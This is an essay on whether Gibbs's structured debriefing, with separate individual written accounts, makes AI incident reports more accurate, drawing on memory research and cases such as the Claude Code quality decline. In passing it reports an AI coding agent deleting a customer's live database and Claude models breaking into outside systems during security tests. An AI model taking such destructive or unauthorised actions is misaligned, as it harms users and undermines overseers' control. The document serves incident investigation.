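# Structured debriefing for AI incident reviews: does separating description, feelings and evaluation make reports more accurate?

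## Gibbs's structured debriefing and the AI incident review

Companies that develop artificial intelligence hold post-incident reviews when a model, or a product built on one, goes wrong. Reviewers try to establish what happened, why it happened and what to change, and they write up their findings in an incident report. They are often the people whose decisions are in question. They could borrow a method from education. In *Learning by Doing* (1988), Graham Gibbs, a specialist in teaching methods at Oxford Polytechnic, set out a "structured debriefing" in which a group describes an experience, then reports its feelings, then judges the experience, and only afterwards tries to explain it and plan changes. The question for AI incident reviews is whether keeping those steps apart makes the reports more accurate.

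One incident to consider is from the spring of 2026, when users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for weeks that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long thinking made the screen look frozen. On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working but lost its earlier reasoning. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short; a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each change reached different users on a different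 schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce it.

Anthropic's summary of the first change mixes several kinds of claim that a review team has to separate. In a few sentences, it gives the date and the setting, the reason for the change, the verdict that this "was the wrong tradeoff", and the date of the reversal. Anyone with the release log can check the dates, but no log can settle the reason, which is an explanation, or the verdict, which is an evaluation. Before release, internal tests had shown medium effort to be slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. "Wrong" could mean that the choice was bad on that evidence, or that it was reasonable but turned out badly.

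### Blameless reviews and the people who read them

Software companies had established ways of reviewing incidents before they began using AI agents. They usually call an incident report a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or downtime beyond a threshold.

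Google also wants its postmortems to be blameless. A blameless review looks for causes in systems and conditions and does not punish individuals for honest mistakes. The practice came from healthcare and aviation, and the main argument for it is that people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. Google goes further and has the writer assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. That assumption is sensible in a meeting but less suited to a factual report, because a review should find out whether people acted reasonably on what they knew.

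A case that the online marketplace Etsy (2016) published with its guide to debriefing shows how this approach can make a report more accurate. After a nine-minute outage, an engineer told the meeting that he just hadn't been paying attention, and his colleagues were ready to write down "engineer error". The facilitator asked him to go back through what he had done before the release. He put the page of test results on the big screen and read out that zero tests had failed, but a colleague read the number as eight. The small italic font had slashed zeros, which made an eight easy to mistake for a zero. Most of the people in the room had misread the digit too, so inattention was the wrong explanation, although the engineer sincerely believed it.

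Incident reviews across the industry follow a similar course. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices* draws on answers from more than 50 teams. Teams detect and mitigate the incident, pause, and then have the people involved analyse it. For larger failures, a wider group reviews it again. Many companies aim to finish the analysis within 36 to 48 hours. The sample probably leans towards teams that already take incidents seriously, as the newsletter acknowledges. Even so, John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, told the newsletter that most teams write their reports to file them, and that hardly anyone learns from them.

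A report's readership also affects what goes into it. At Google, senior engineers check the draft for completeness before it goes to a wider engineering audience. An AI developer also has readers outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic executives first attributed the complaints about Claude Code to changes that the company had made for speed and in response to feedback about usage, and had listed in its public changelog. The company later conceded three missteps in an engineering post, when it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers who had heard the first explanation had some reason to be wary of the second.

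The law also requires teams to report some more serious failures to the authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines. The European Union's AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of such an incident. A coding agent that becomes forgetful falls well below these thresholds. When a failure does meet them, a team may have to submit its first report before it understands what went wrong.

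### The seven stages

Gibbs's instructions for structured debriefing, barely two pages long, start with three complaints about ordinary debriefings. Discussion often jumps from a superficial description to premature conclusions about what to do next. After an especially powerful experience, a group may never get beyond what happened and how it felt. And when a group has dealt badly with description and feelings, people return to them later, when they should be making plans. Etsy's meeting about the nine-minute outage was a sentence or two away from jumping to premature conclusions.

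The remedy is a fixed sequence of seven stages. Gibbs relates it to the learning cycle of the educational theorist David Kolb, in which people have an experience, reflect on it, form general ideas and try them out. The groupings in the table come from an example Gibbs gives.

| Stage | What people answer | Grouping in Gibbs's example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What happened? No judgements or conclusions yet | Each person alone, making notes |
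| Feelings | What were your reactions and feelings? No analysis yet | Pairs |
| Evaluation | What was good or bad about the experience? | None given |
| Analysis | What was really going on? Did people's experiences differ in important ways? Outside ideas are welcome | Groups of four |
| General conclusions | What follows, in general, from the experiences and the analysis? | Whole group |
| Specific conclusions | What follows about your own situation or way of working? | Alone, then on posters |
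| Personal action plans | What will you do differently next time, and what steps will you take? | Alone, then reported to the whole group |

Gibbs observes that learners have trouble moving cleanly from one stage to the next, so he suggests changing the grouping each time the subject changes and having the group leader say which stage they are in. The same trouble appears in the worked example in the University of Edinburgh's *Gibbs' Reflective Cycle*. Under "description", a student writing about a group assignment remarks that the group had not planned much time for rewriting if something went wrong, which is already partly a diagnosis.

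Gibbs puts evaluation third, before analysis, though people who know the method second-hand sometimes place it at the end, as a final verdict. His sample script for a group leader goes straight from feelings to what was good and bad. A team that follows him exactly therefore judges its decisions before it has worked out why events happened as they did, and an incident review has good reason to reverse that order.

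Most people now learn the method as a six-stage cycle: description, feelings, evaluation, analysis, conclusion and action plan. The University of Warwick's *Models and Methods* points out that Gibbs had two stages of conclusions, which most later versions combine into one. In the Claude Code case, a general conclusion might be that a change can pass every test in use and still harm the product. A specific one might be that too few of Anthropic's own staff were using the exact version that customers had. When an AI team has only one conclusion stage, the specific conclusion is easier to leave out because it concerns the habits of the people at the debriefing.

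Gibbs wrote this advice for teachers. His book's examples are trainee nurses, social workers and welders, and he suggests using the debriefing after an experience such as a work placement, or a substitute such as a role play. He recommends it for role play in particular because participants can feel defensive about how they behaved and find it hard to separate the particular case from the general lesson. People who have to explain an outage can feel defensive too. But Gibbs wanted learners to do better next time, and an accurate record was at most a by-product. None of his seven stages involves comparing a description with a log or a recording. When accounts differ, he takes the difference into the analysis stage as a fact about how people experienced the event, whereas incident reviewers have to ask which account is right.

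Elsewhere in the same book, Gibbs is more exacting about evidence. In his procedure for peer appraisal, anyone who asserts that something happened should be asked "How do you know?". He recommends video for prompting detailed recall and warns diary-keepers that much of the detail fades within 24 hours. His debriefing procedure includes none of these measures, so a developer who wants accurate reports would have to add them. The case that the method improves accuracy therefore has to rest on research into memory, judgement and investigation, which Gibbs was not doing.

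### What it means for a report to be accurate

Accuracy is the share of a report's checkable statements that are correct. Completeness is the share of the known relevant facts that the report states correctly. In symbols:

- accuracy = correct statements ÷ (correct + incorrect statements)
- completeness = correct statements ÷ known relevant facts

Psychologists who study witnesses make the same distinction. Shapira and Pansky (2019) separate the chance that a witness correctly remembers a given detail of an event from the chance that a detail the witness reports is correct. They mention occupational accidents and security incidents among the settings where this matters. Terms vary, though, which can mislead readers. *That's not what you said the first time* explains that laboratory studies of memory typically use "accuracy" for the proportion of studied items that people recall, which is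 a measure of completeness.

Accuracy and completeness can move in opposite directions. *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* includes a comparison group of witnesses without a stammer. In free recall, they gave on average about 47 correct details and 3 wrong ones, an accuracy of 0.93. Over the whole interview, including the cued questions that followed, they gave about 76 correct details and 11 wrong ones, and accuracy fell to 0.87. Measuring completeness requires a list of what there was to report. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* used a list of 111 items of information about the event, and average completeness in the three groups ranged from 34% to 51%. A team reviewing a real failure doesn't start with such a list, so it can measure completeness only against the findings of the fullest later investigation.

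The distinction creates a problem when a developer reports on itself, because the easiest way to be accurate is to report very little. Every statement in the explanation that Anthropic's executives first gave, as Fortune relayed it, could have been true even if the explanation left out a bug.

A report can be wrong about events, about their causes, or in how it judges people's decisions. Errors about events are common in second-hand accounts. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared 253 records of incidents involving AI agents with the most detailed source they could open for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, about three in ten, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Sources contradicted another 2, and 7 remained unconfirmed. But that source was sometimes the company's own postmortem, so the comparison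 offers little evidence of how often developers get their own events wrong.

One of the two contradicted records had the event right but the cause wrong. A headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Reports rarely test the causes they name, and Wang and colleagues built a way to do so. They reconstruct an incident offline in two copies that differ only in the blamed cause, then run current models in both. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the report attributed this to a set-up in which development work and the live site shared that database. In the reconstruction, models wiped the live data in about half the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This is decent evidence that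 the blamed cause can produce the harm, but it cannot prove that it did so at Replit, since the researchers had no access to the company's logs.

Judgements are harder to mark right or wrong because no log entry can confirm a verdict such as "the wrong tradeoff". Readers can check whether the verdict fits the decision-time record, which is the evidence the decision-makers had when they chose. One report can fail in all of these ways. Anthropic had to revise its first account of Claude models that broke into outside systems during security tests, because the account had missed an incident, relied on what the models said they believed, and judged the episodes closer to operational failures than the fuller evidence allowed.

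### How far AI incident analysis has come

AI developers have few established methods of their own for analysing incidents. Sidhu and colleagues, who surveyed the field in July 2026, call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". They describe two pieces of work on analysing single incidents. One, from 2024, used language models to infer candidate causes from existing reports. The other, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), sorts possible causes into flaws in how developers built the system, conditions in which it was working, and errors in how the agent perceived, understood or decided. Ezell and colleagues also complain that public incident databases leave out what an investigator would most need, such as activity logs and the agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. When they wrote, EU guidance called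 for root cause analysis without describing how to conduct it.

Official frameworks for incident reports differ in how much detail they require about causes, and when. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's template starts with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD's framework requires reporters to classify causes in detail from the outset, using categories such as overreliance and human error. There is also a more basic disagreement about the purpose of a report, which determines the facts it needs to include. A report could support causal analysis, flag cases that deserve a proper investigation, or contribute to statistics about patterns.

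Under analysis, Sidhu and colleagues list open problems in designing datasets and forecasting future incidents, but not the problem of how a team should get a true account from its own members. Yet people remain an important source of information even where machines log everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Users' complaints also revealed the Claude Code decline.

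Medicine has come closest to a full procedure for reviewing AI incidents. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, adapt the blameless conferences at which surgeons review cases that ended badly. They doubt that the surgical model can be applied unchanged, because AI systems change from version to version, often belong to an outside vendor, may depend on hidden instructions, and sometimes do not repeat a failure when staff try to reproduce it. In their procedure, staff therefore preserve the prompt, the output, the model version and the logs before any group discussion, a step that Gibbs's debriefing lacks. The procedure separates description from evaluation less carefully, since the reporting clinician uses a single intake form to record what the system produced, what was wrong with it and what it should have produced instead.

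Two clinicians applied Mui and colleagues' classification to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 labels. Judging by the initials in the results, both clinicians were co-authors of the framework. Their agreement suggests that people who know the classification well can apply it consistently, but it doesn't show that the classification finds the right causes. Mui and colleagues say that it still needs testing on new cases as they arise.

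## Collecting separate accounts before the group meets

An incident review starts once the incident is under control and someone has preserved the logs. Everyone who took part or saw some of what happened first writes down what they remember, alone, before the review meeting and before reading a colleague's version in a shared chat. Gibbs also has people start with their own notes, but incident reviews do so because once colleagues have talked, nobody can tell how many of them independently remember a fact they all agree on.

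Suppose an AI agent has deleted a customer's files, and four engineers tell the meeting that somebody had switched off the confirmation prompt that morning. The reviewers have four pieces of evidence if each engineer wrote this down separately before the meeting, but only one, possibly mistaken, if three of them had only heard it from the fourth.

### How memory conformity works

Memory conformity means taking another witness's account, including its errors, into one's own memory. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (2024) gives the example of a witness who saw a criminal in a grey coat but testifies that the coat was brown, because another witness said so. In an early experiment, pairs of people studied a list of words and then took turns answering questions about it. The first person's answer strongly influenced the second person's.

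Later experiments come closer to a real incident. Two people watch different versions of a video, believing they are the same, then talk about it and answer questions separately. Because the versions differ, researchers can trace a detail from one person to the other. *Recounting a Common Experience* (Vredeveldt and van Koppen, 2018) cites a well-known experiment of this kind by Fiona Gabbert and colleagues. After the discussion, 71% of the witnesses reported things that were not in the version they had watched.

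One reason people accept a colleague's account is that they often have nothing to compare it with. *Writing Alone or Together* (Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and van Koppen, 2018) gives the example of a police officer who has not yet thought about the colour of a suspect's jacket. If his partner says it was red, he may go along with it. If he has already written "black" in his own report, he is more likely to notice the conflict and raise it. Psychologists call this discrepancy detection, and it is the main theoretical reason for writing separate accounts before discussing them.

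Engineers dealing with an outage have to talk to each other, so their accounts will already conform to some extent before any review starts. A team can still prevent further conformity by asking for the accounts as soon as the emergency is over and asking people to note what they learned from someone else.

### Pairs who discussed a video

*Detrimental Effects of Post-Incident Debriefing on Memory and Psychological Responses* (Paterson, Whittle and Kemp, 2014) reports the experiment most directly relevant to debriefing. Paterson and colleagues studied Critical Incident Stress Debriefing, a group session that emergency services hold after traumatic events to try to prevent post-traumatic stress. Its purpose differs from Gibbs's, but in its seven stages participants also describe the facts before their emotions. The researchers tested the factual and emotional parts separately.

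Seventy-four first-year students sat in pairs at neighbouring computers, unable to see each other's screens, and each watched a five-minute film of a forensic autopsy. The film had two versions that differed in nine details, such as whether the body was found in a car park on 25 January or in a park on 25 February. After a short unrelated task, some pairs spent five to ten minutes discussing the facts of the film and avoiding their feelings, while others discussed their feelings and avoided the facts. Students in the control group each wrote about their weekend. Everyone then worked alone, first writing down all they could remember and then marking 28 statements about the film as true or false. The analysis covers 71 students because three turned out to have seen medical material before.

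| Average result | Discussed facts | Discussed emotions | No discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items in free recall | 25.0 | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Items that only the partner's version contained | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Confabulated items, found in neither version | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| Share of free recall that was correct | 88.8% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct true-or-false answers on the nine differing details | 58.2% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

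Students who had discussed the facts each picked up about one detail from a film they had never seen. They judged 58% of the true-or-false statements about the nine differing details correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The three groups did equally well on the other 19 statements, so the discussion reduced accuracy where the partners had different information. The facts group also recalled a few more correct items than the others, but this could easily be due to chance.

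Students who talked about their emotions took almost nothing from their partners, but they confabulated more than twice as many items as the control group. Paterson and colleagues suspect that concentrating on feelings made these students less strict about which facts they wrote down afterwards. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The two discussion groups were both about 88% accurate, but for different reasons.

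The facts group was also more confident in its wrong answers, averaging 1.62, compared with 0.78 for the emotions group and 0.83 for the controls. The students rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so an average below 1 is possible only if the ratings for wrong answers were divided by all nine items. A group with more wrong answers would then score higher even if it was no more confident in them. Dividing by the number of wrong answers gives roughly 3.9 for the facts group, 2.8 for the emotions group and 2.9 for the controls. The overconfidence therefore looks real, though smaller than the published averages suggest.

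None of the groups went through the facts and then their feelings, so the experiment cannot show whether Gibbs's order makes people more accurate than another order would. No group wrote an account before talking either, so the results show a danger of discussion but not whether writing first reduces it. Paterson and colleagues suggest recording individual testimony first, and say that the idea needs research. The experiment was also small, it tested memory within minutes, and its analysis treated the two members of a pair as independent.

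Like these pairs, members of an AI team often see different versions of an incident. One engineer watches an internal build while a support worker reads complaints about the public one, and both may correctly describe what they saw. If people in the Claude Code case had merged their recollections early, they could easily have lost the differences that pointed to three separate causes.

### A full debriefing with planted errors

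*An analogue study of the effects of Psychological Debriefing on eyewitness memory* (Devilly, Varker and colleagues, 2007) tested a complete session. The researchers showed 61 adults a ten-minute film of emergency workers at a car crash. A psychologist then led some of them, in small groups, through a 40-minute debriefing in which they described what they saw, thought and felt. In about half of these groups, an accomplice of the researchers posed as a participant and introduced three errors. She said that the dead man wore black trousers (they were dark blue), that several workers wore coloured or white hard hats (only one person had a white one), and that two helicopters had circled overhead (the film showed none).

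Of the three planted errors, only the one about helicopters reliably affected what people reported. People who had heard about the helicopters were more likely to report seeing them, both that day and a month later. Evidently, a planted error does not always spread, even when someone states it confidently to a small group.

Participants in the groups without planted errors discussed facts before feelings, the order Gibbs recommends, and remembered the film about as well as participants who spent the 40 minutes on a coffee break. They answered 6.8 of the 13 questions about the victims correctly, against 6.9 for the coffee-break participants, and 5.2 of the 12 questions about background details, against 4.7. This is mildly reassuring about the sequence, but no group took the stages in a different order, so the study can't show what effect the order had. The coffee-break participants were also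 free to discuss the film, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have remembered it without any discussion.

In Devilly and colleagues' study, people's confidence was some guide to their accuracy at first, but hardly any after a month. On the day itself, confidence per answer was about 3.6 out of 5 for right answers and 2.6 for wrong ones. After a month, it was about 2.3 for right answers and 2.4 for wrong ones. The study also reports that by then people were more confident in their incorrect memories than in their correct ones. That conclusion doesn't hold up well, because the confidence scores appear to be totals and people were getting about 16 of the 25 questions wrong, which would raise the total for wrong answers.

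Neither experiment shows whether the problem comes from reviewing the facts or from reviewing them in a group. *The effect of post-incident discussion on psychological wellbeing and memory integrity* (Bukalo, 2014), a master's thesis at the University of Sydney, varied the two separately. Its 177 student participants watched an autopsy film and then reviewed the facts, their emotions or an unrelated subject, either individually or in a group. The students who discussed the facts in a group took in more misinformation and were the most confident in their memories. This suggests that the group setting is the problem and that a team could still have people review the facts on their own.

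### Whether discussion also corrects mistakes

Colleagues in an incident meeting can also correct each other and remind each other of details. Experiments on memory conformity are poorly suited to detecting these benefits, because the researchers introduce an error, either by planting it or by showing partners different films, and then track whether it spreads. When people have witnessed the same event, a second witness may know that the first is wrong.

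Psychologists who study remembering in groups do find such corrections, which they call error pruning. They also find that a group that remembers together usually recalls less than the same people recall separately, because each person's way of searching memory disrupts the others'. *Positive and negative effects of collaboration on suggestibility and false memory* describes how group members can filter out each other's false memories, and extends the idea to groups who see and hear each other online, as many engineering teams do.

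Vredeveldt and van Koppen tested whether interviewing people alone first lets a later joint interview reduce errors without losing correct details. They showed 75 pairs of strangers a 70-second video and interviewed everyone alone. They then interviewed a third of the pairs separately again and the rest jointly. In the second interview, the joint pairs left out 21% of the correct details they had given earlier, compared with 11% for people interviewed alone. Joint pairs with no special instructions also dropped 30% of their earlier errors, compared with 18% for people interviewed alone. Over the first two interviews combined, the joint pairs gave about as many correct details as the others (54 or 55, compared with 58) and fewer errors (about 12, compared with 15).

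The gain in accuracy was modest. Neither joint group differed from the separate pairs by quite enough to pass Vredeveldt and van Koppen's strict statistical test, and after a third interview, which everyone gave alone, the totals no longer differed reliably. Still, holding a joint interview second did no harm, and they recommend interviewing witnesses separately first and then together. They also told half of the joint pairs to listen closely and build on each other's answers. Pairs who did this of their own accord remembered more, but the instruction had no effect, so a facilitator should not expect much from reminding people to listen well.

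Police officers are a closer match for engineers, since they write reports about events they took part in. Vredeveldt and colleagues sent 86 Dutch officers in pairs to deal with a police trainer posing as a suspicious man in a parked car, and filmed the encounters. Some pairs wrote a joint report straight away. The others wrote individual reports first, then a joint one with those reports at hand.

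The immediate joint reports contained 91 details on average, while two separate reports together contained 127. The joint reports lost the most detail about what the officers and other people had done, which is the information a review needs most. Working together did not reduce errors, since 7.1% of the details in the joint reports were wrong, compared with 6.1% in the separate ones. Vredeveldt and colleagues suggest that police culture discourages officers from contradicting a partner. Teams that pride themselves on being supportive may have a similar problem.

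When officers wrote alone first, 3.9% of the details in their later joint reports were wrong, compared with 7.1% for officers who went straight to a joint report. No pair wrote two joint reports for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from recalling the event a second time. The later joint reports were also no more detailed than those written straight away. They contained 87 details, far fewer than the officers had written separately, so a team that keeps only the agreed version loses much of what its members knew.

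In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Postincident conferring by law enforcement officers* (Hope, Gabbert and Fraser, 2013), 300 armed officers took part in a staged crime, and some were allowed to confer while writing their statements. Errors passed between colleagues, but the final statements of officers who conferred were as accurate overall as those of officers who did not. The officers who conferred were also more confident. Officers who had written a statement before conferring took none of their colleagues' errors into their final accounts, even though 59% of them chose to change their statements after the discussion, according to Vredeveldt and colleagues. In teams whose members had not written first, almost half of the errors that someone mentioned were later repeated by at least one colleague.

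The objection is therefore partly right. Discussion can make a joint account more accurate, and it doesn't always make individual accounts less accurate. But it can also spread one person's error to others and make them surer of it. Reviewers who compare the accounts will then find fewer disagreements. Having people write their accounts before they meet preserves a record of their disagreements, and the group can still correct errors afterwards.

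However, recalling an event can sometimes make people more open to misinformation. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, showed students a 42-minute television thriller. Some then answered 33 questions about it while others played a computer game. All of them then read a synopsis containing some false details. On a test straight afterwards, those who had answered the questions gave the false detail for 34% of the items the synopsis had got wrong, compared with 23% for the others. This is probably because the questions drew their attention to those details in the synopsis.

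When Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 hours between the synopsis and the last test, the extra errors disappeared, and the students who had answered questions early were more accurate overall than those who had not (60% against 46%). An earlier experiment by other researchers still found the harm after a week, so a delay may not always remove it. None of these students could look back at their first answers, whereas Vredeveldt's officers could. The safest conclusion for a review is that the written account itself provides the protection. A team should keep the first account as written and treat whatever people say after the meeting as a later statement.

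Many teams now have a language model summarise the incident channel. Someone who reads that summary before writing their own account is in much the same position as the students who received the synopsis in that experiment. If the summary contains an error, everyone who reads it gets the same error.

### Better ways of asking

Most incident forms use free recall, which means asking people to "write down what happened." This keeps the investigator's assumptions out of the answer, but people leave a lot out because they stop when they run out of obvious things to report.

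The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview for the police, using research on memory to help witnesses recall more. The interviewer asks witnesses to imagine themselves back in the situation, including what they could see and how they felt, and to report everything, even details that seem trivial. Witnesses then go over the event in more than one way, because a detail they miss one way may come back another. The method requires a trained interviewer and a lot of time, which a company may not have for every engineer after every incident.

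Written forms can use some of these techniques. Gabbert, Hope and Fisher developed the Self-Administered Interview, a police form that witnesses complete without an interviewer. MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019), in *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)*, adapted it for accidents at work. They cite a review of 15 studies in which the police form raised the number of correct details by 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect that is about the same size as the cognitive interview's.

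Witnesses start SAW-IT by thinking back to what they were sensing and experiencing at the time. They then write freely about what happened before, during and after the incident, and sketch the scene. Next, they go through a checklist of topics, such as equipment, documents, working conditions and people, and add anything it brings to mind. On the last page, they can add anything relevant that the form has missed. Reminders not to guess appear throughout.

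To test it, MacLean and colleagues showed students a short video in which a forklift truck hits a pedestrian. Some students then completed SAW-IT, and others completed a one-page form modelled on one used by a large construction company. The analysis covers 104 students. Those using SAW-IT gave an average of 20.0 correct details, 40% more than the 14.3 given on the ordinary form. They also gave more fine-grained details, 4.9 against 3.7. A fine-grained detail might be "white hard hat" rather than "hat". Accuracy was 85% with both forms.

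Students using SAW-IT also gave far more opinions, 10.9 per person against 4.0 with the ordinary form. MacLean and colleagues rightly left these out of the accuracy figure, but anyone who reads the forms still has to pick them out. At some point, 18 of the 45 students were also unsure what to do on the SAW-IT form, twice as many as with the ordinary form. Much of the confusion concerned the checklist, so an AI team should write its own in words its staff already use.

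A form that draws out more correct information can also draw out a higher proportion of errors. In *Improving workplace incident investigations by enhancing memory recall*, MacLean, Stinson and colleagues (2011) had 196 people watch a video of a workplace accident and then report it on either a standard form or one based on memory research. The memory-based form produced significantly more correct information, but a larger share of what people wrote was wrong. That trade-off is usually worth accepting in an incident review, because reviewers can catch some of the extra errors by checking the logs, but they cannot recover a detail that nobody wrote down. Before reporting, some participants discussed the accident with other witnesses, some thought about it alone and some did an unrelated task. Which of these they did made no significant difference to their reports, another sign that discussion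 does not always do harm.

In timeline methods, people place what they remember in order along a line, then add details around each point. These methods suit incidents in which the order of events is hard to work out, as it often is when a model, its tools and several engineers all act within a few minutes. Telling people to be chronological is less effective. The ordinary form in the forklift experiment asked for events in order, with times and "very specific and descriptive detail", but people still reported less with it than with SAW-IT.

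Some teams would rather interview people than have them write. Police1's *Stress & memory* summarises a simulated shooting in which officers told interviewers far more than they put in written reports, though the written reports were more factual. It also reports that officers who had conferred briefly made fewer errors. The summary comes from the research centre that ran the simulation, so it deserves less weight than the experiments above. A sensible compromise is to have everyone write first and then interview the few people whose accounts matter most.

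A report form can't undo what people have already heard. In the forklift experiment, MacLean and colleagues showed all the students the same collision on video, then gave each of them a file on the driver's safety record before the report. Students who read that the driver had a history of accidents assigned him 47% of the cause and the pedestrians 18%. Those who read that his record was clean assigned him 27% and the pedestrians 33%.

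SAW-IT did not remove this bias, according to the summary of the research, although MacLean and colleagues concede in their discussion that they had too few participants to test whether the form reduced it. They had excluded 49 of the 153 students because their ratings of the driver's record did not match the file. Until someone runs a larger test, a team should assume that it has to keep such background from people until they have written their accounts. In an AI company, this could be a reminder that the same group shipped a faulty release last month, or that this model "always does that".

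### Instructions for an AI team

A team should collect the accounts on the first day, because memory gets worse with delay. Porter, Ready and Alpert (2018) tested 87 police officers on simulated shootings and found that a two-day delay made them worse at recognising some correct details. In Devilly's experiment, people answered about 45% of the questions correctly on the same day and 35% a month later.

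A facilitator who played no part in the incident can organise this in five steps:

1. List everyone who saw or decided something relevant. Include the people who approved the change, ran the evaluations or read the users' complaints, as well as the engineers who fixed the fault.
2. Send each person the same request. Leave out any suspected cause and anybody's track record, and ask people to pause discussion of the incident until they have replied.
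3. Have them write in private documents, and lock each one with the time of submission.
4. Read all the accounts before the meeting and list where they differ. Show the group that list before anyone speaks, since the first speaker can sway the rest.
5. Let people consult their own accounts in the meeting. If someone changes their mind, add a dated note saying what changed it, and leave the original as it was.

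People should also write their accounts before they open the logs. An engineer who reads the log first may later struggle to say what they knew at the time. *Write Before You Watch* (Farber, 2024) deals with the same choice in policing, where the question is whether officers may view body-camera footage before they write a report.

The request itself can be short:

> Please write down what you remember of this incident, on your own, before you look at the incident channel, the logs, any summary or anyone else's account. Allow about half an hour. Include small details. If you don't remember something, please say so rather than guess.

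If the company can promise that it will not use the accounts to punish anyone, the request should say that too. MacLean and colleagues recommend telling witnesses so where it is true. The following prompts adapt SAW-IT to AI work, with a timeline added:

- **Setting.** Think back to when you first noticed the problem, or when you made or approved the change. Where were you, what were you working on, and what was on your screen?
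- **Free account.** Write down everything you remember from before, during and after the incident, in whatever order it comes.
- **Sketch.** Draw the path from the user's request to what the model did, with any tools it used. Mark the parts you could see yourself.
- **Timeline.** Put the events in order along a line. Mark which times you are sure of and which are estimates.
- **Checklist.** Do you remember anything about the model version, its hidden instructions, its tools and permissions, test results, alerts, users' complaints, handovers or time pressure?
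- **Other people.** What had you already heard or read about the incident before writing this, and from whom?
- **Anything else.** What do you remember that none of these questions covered?

When a failure develops slowly, the facilitator should change the request slightly and ask for a separate account of each decision. Someone at Anthropic who helped choose Claude Code's default reasoning effort, for example, may have known nothing about the later bug. Each request should refer to something people can remember, such as a particular release. The requests should also cover other releases from the same period, so that people can't tell which changes the team already suspects.

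## Separating observations from opinions in the factual record

When the group meets, the facilitator has a set of locked accounts, a list of the points where they differ, and whatever the machines recorded. The next step is to combine these into one shared timeline. The timeline contains only observations, meaning things a person perceived or a machine recorded, stated so that somebody else could check them. Verdicts ("the rollout was rushed") and explanations ("the long prompt confused the model") are opinions, and the team keeps them on a separate list. An engineer's hunch about the cause is often worth testing, but only once the team knows what it has to explain.

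There will be plenty to sort, as the witnesses' forms in the forklift experiment showed.

### The closest test

Carla MacLean, who ran that experiment, has since tested the sorting as well. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael (2026) gave professional investigators and students biasing background information and then a witness statement that mixed potential facts with opinions. Everyone had to separate the two, some before judging the statement and the others afterwards. They judged how diagnostic the statement was (roughly, how much it helped in working out what happened), how credible the witness was, and what had probably caused the event.

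| Outcome | Effect of sorting facts from opinions first |
|---|---|
| Opinions misclassified as potential facts | Fewer |
| Diagnostic value of the statement | Professionals rated it lower |
| Credibility of the witness | No effect |
| Likely causes of the event | No effect |

Professionals also misclassified fewer opinions than students did.

The finding about misclassification matters most for a review that follows Gibbs. People who had already judged the statement later accepted more of its opinions as facts, perhaps because a remark stops sounding like an opinion when it fits a conclusion they have already reached. The finding is direct evidence for finishing the description before anyone evaluates or explains.

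However, people who sorted first did not judge the witness or the causes differently from people who sorted afterwards. The second group served as a control for these judgements because they had not yet sorted anything when they judged. Someone can correctly label "he never looks where he's going" as an opinion and still let it influence what they think caused the crash. Everyone had also read the biasing background before making these judgements. MacLean and Schael point to the value of context management, which means controlling what background investigators see and when.

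The lower ratings from professionals are harder to interpret. The professionals may have noticed how little of the statement was left once they set the opinions aside, which would be an improvement, but a lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

There is decent evidence that sorting observations from opinions first keeps opinions out of the factual record, but none yet that it leads to better explanations. Sorting also doesn't ensure that the recorded observations are true. "The alert fired at 09:10" counts as a potential fact even if the alert fired at 09:40. Sorting gives the team a list of statements to check, and after an AI incident it can check many of them against machine records.

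### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person's account | What the person remembers seeing or doing | Exact times, and anything outside their view |
| The full input to the model, including hidden instructions | What the model had to work with | Which part of the input affected the output |
| Tool calls | What the agent tried to do | Whether it worked, unless something recorded the result |
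| Logs of the systems the agent acted on | What changed, and when | Why the agent did it |
| Model version, settings and change log | What was running, and what had changed | Which change did the harm |
| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote on its way to the action | Whether that text drove the action |
| The model's later explanation | What the model answers when asked | Nearly everything else |

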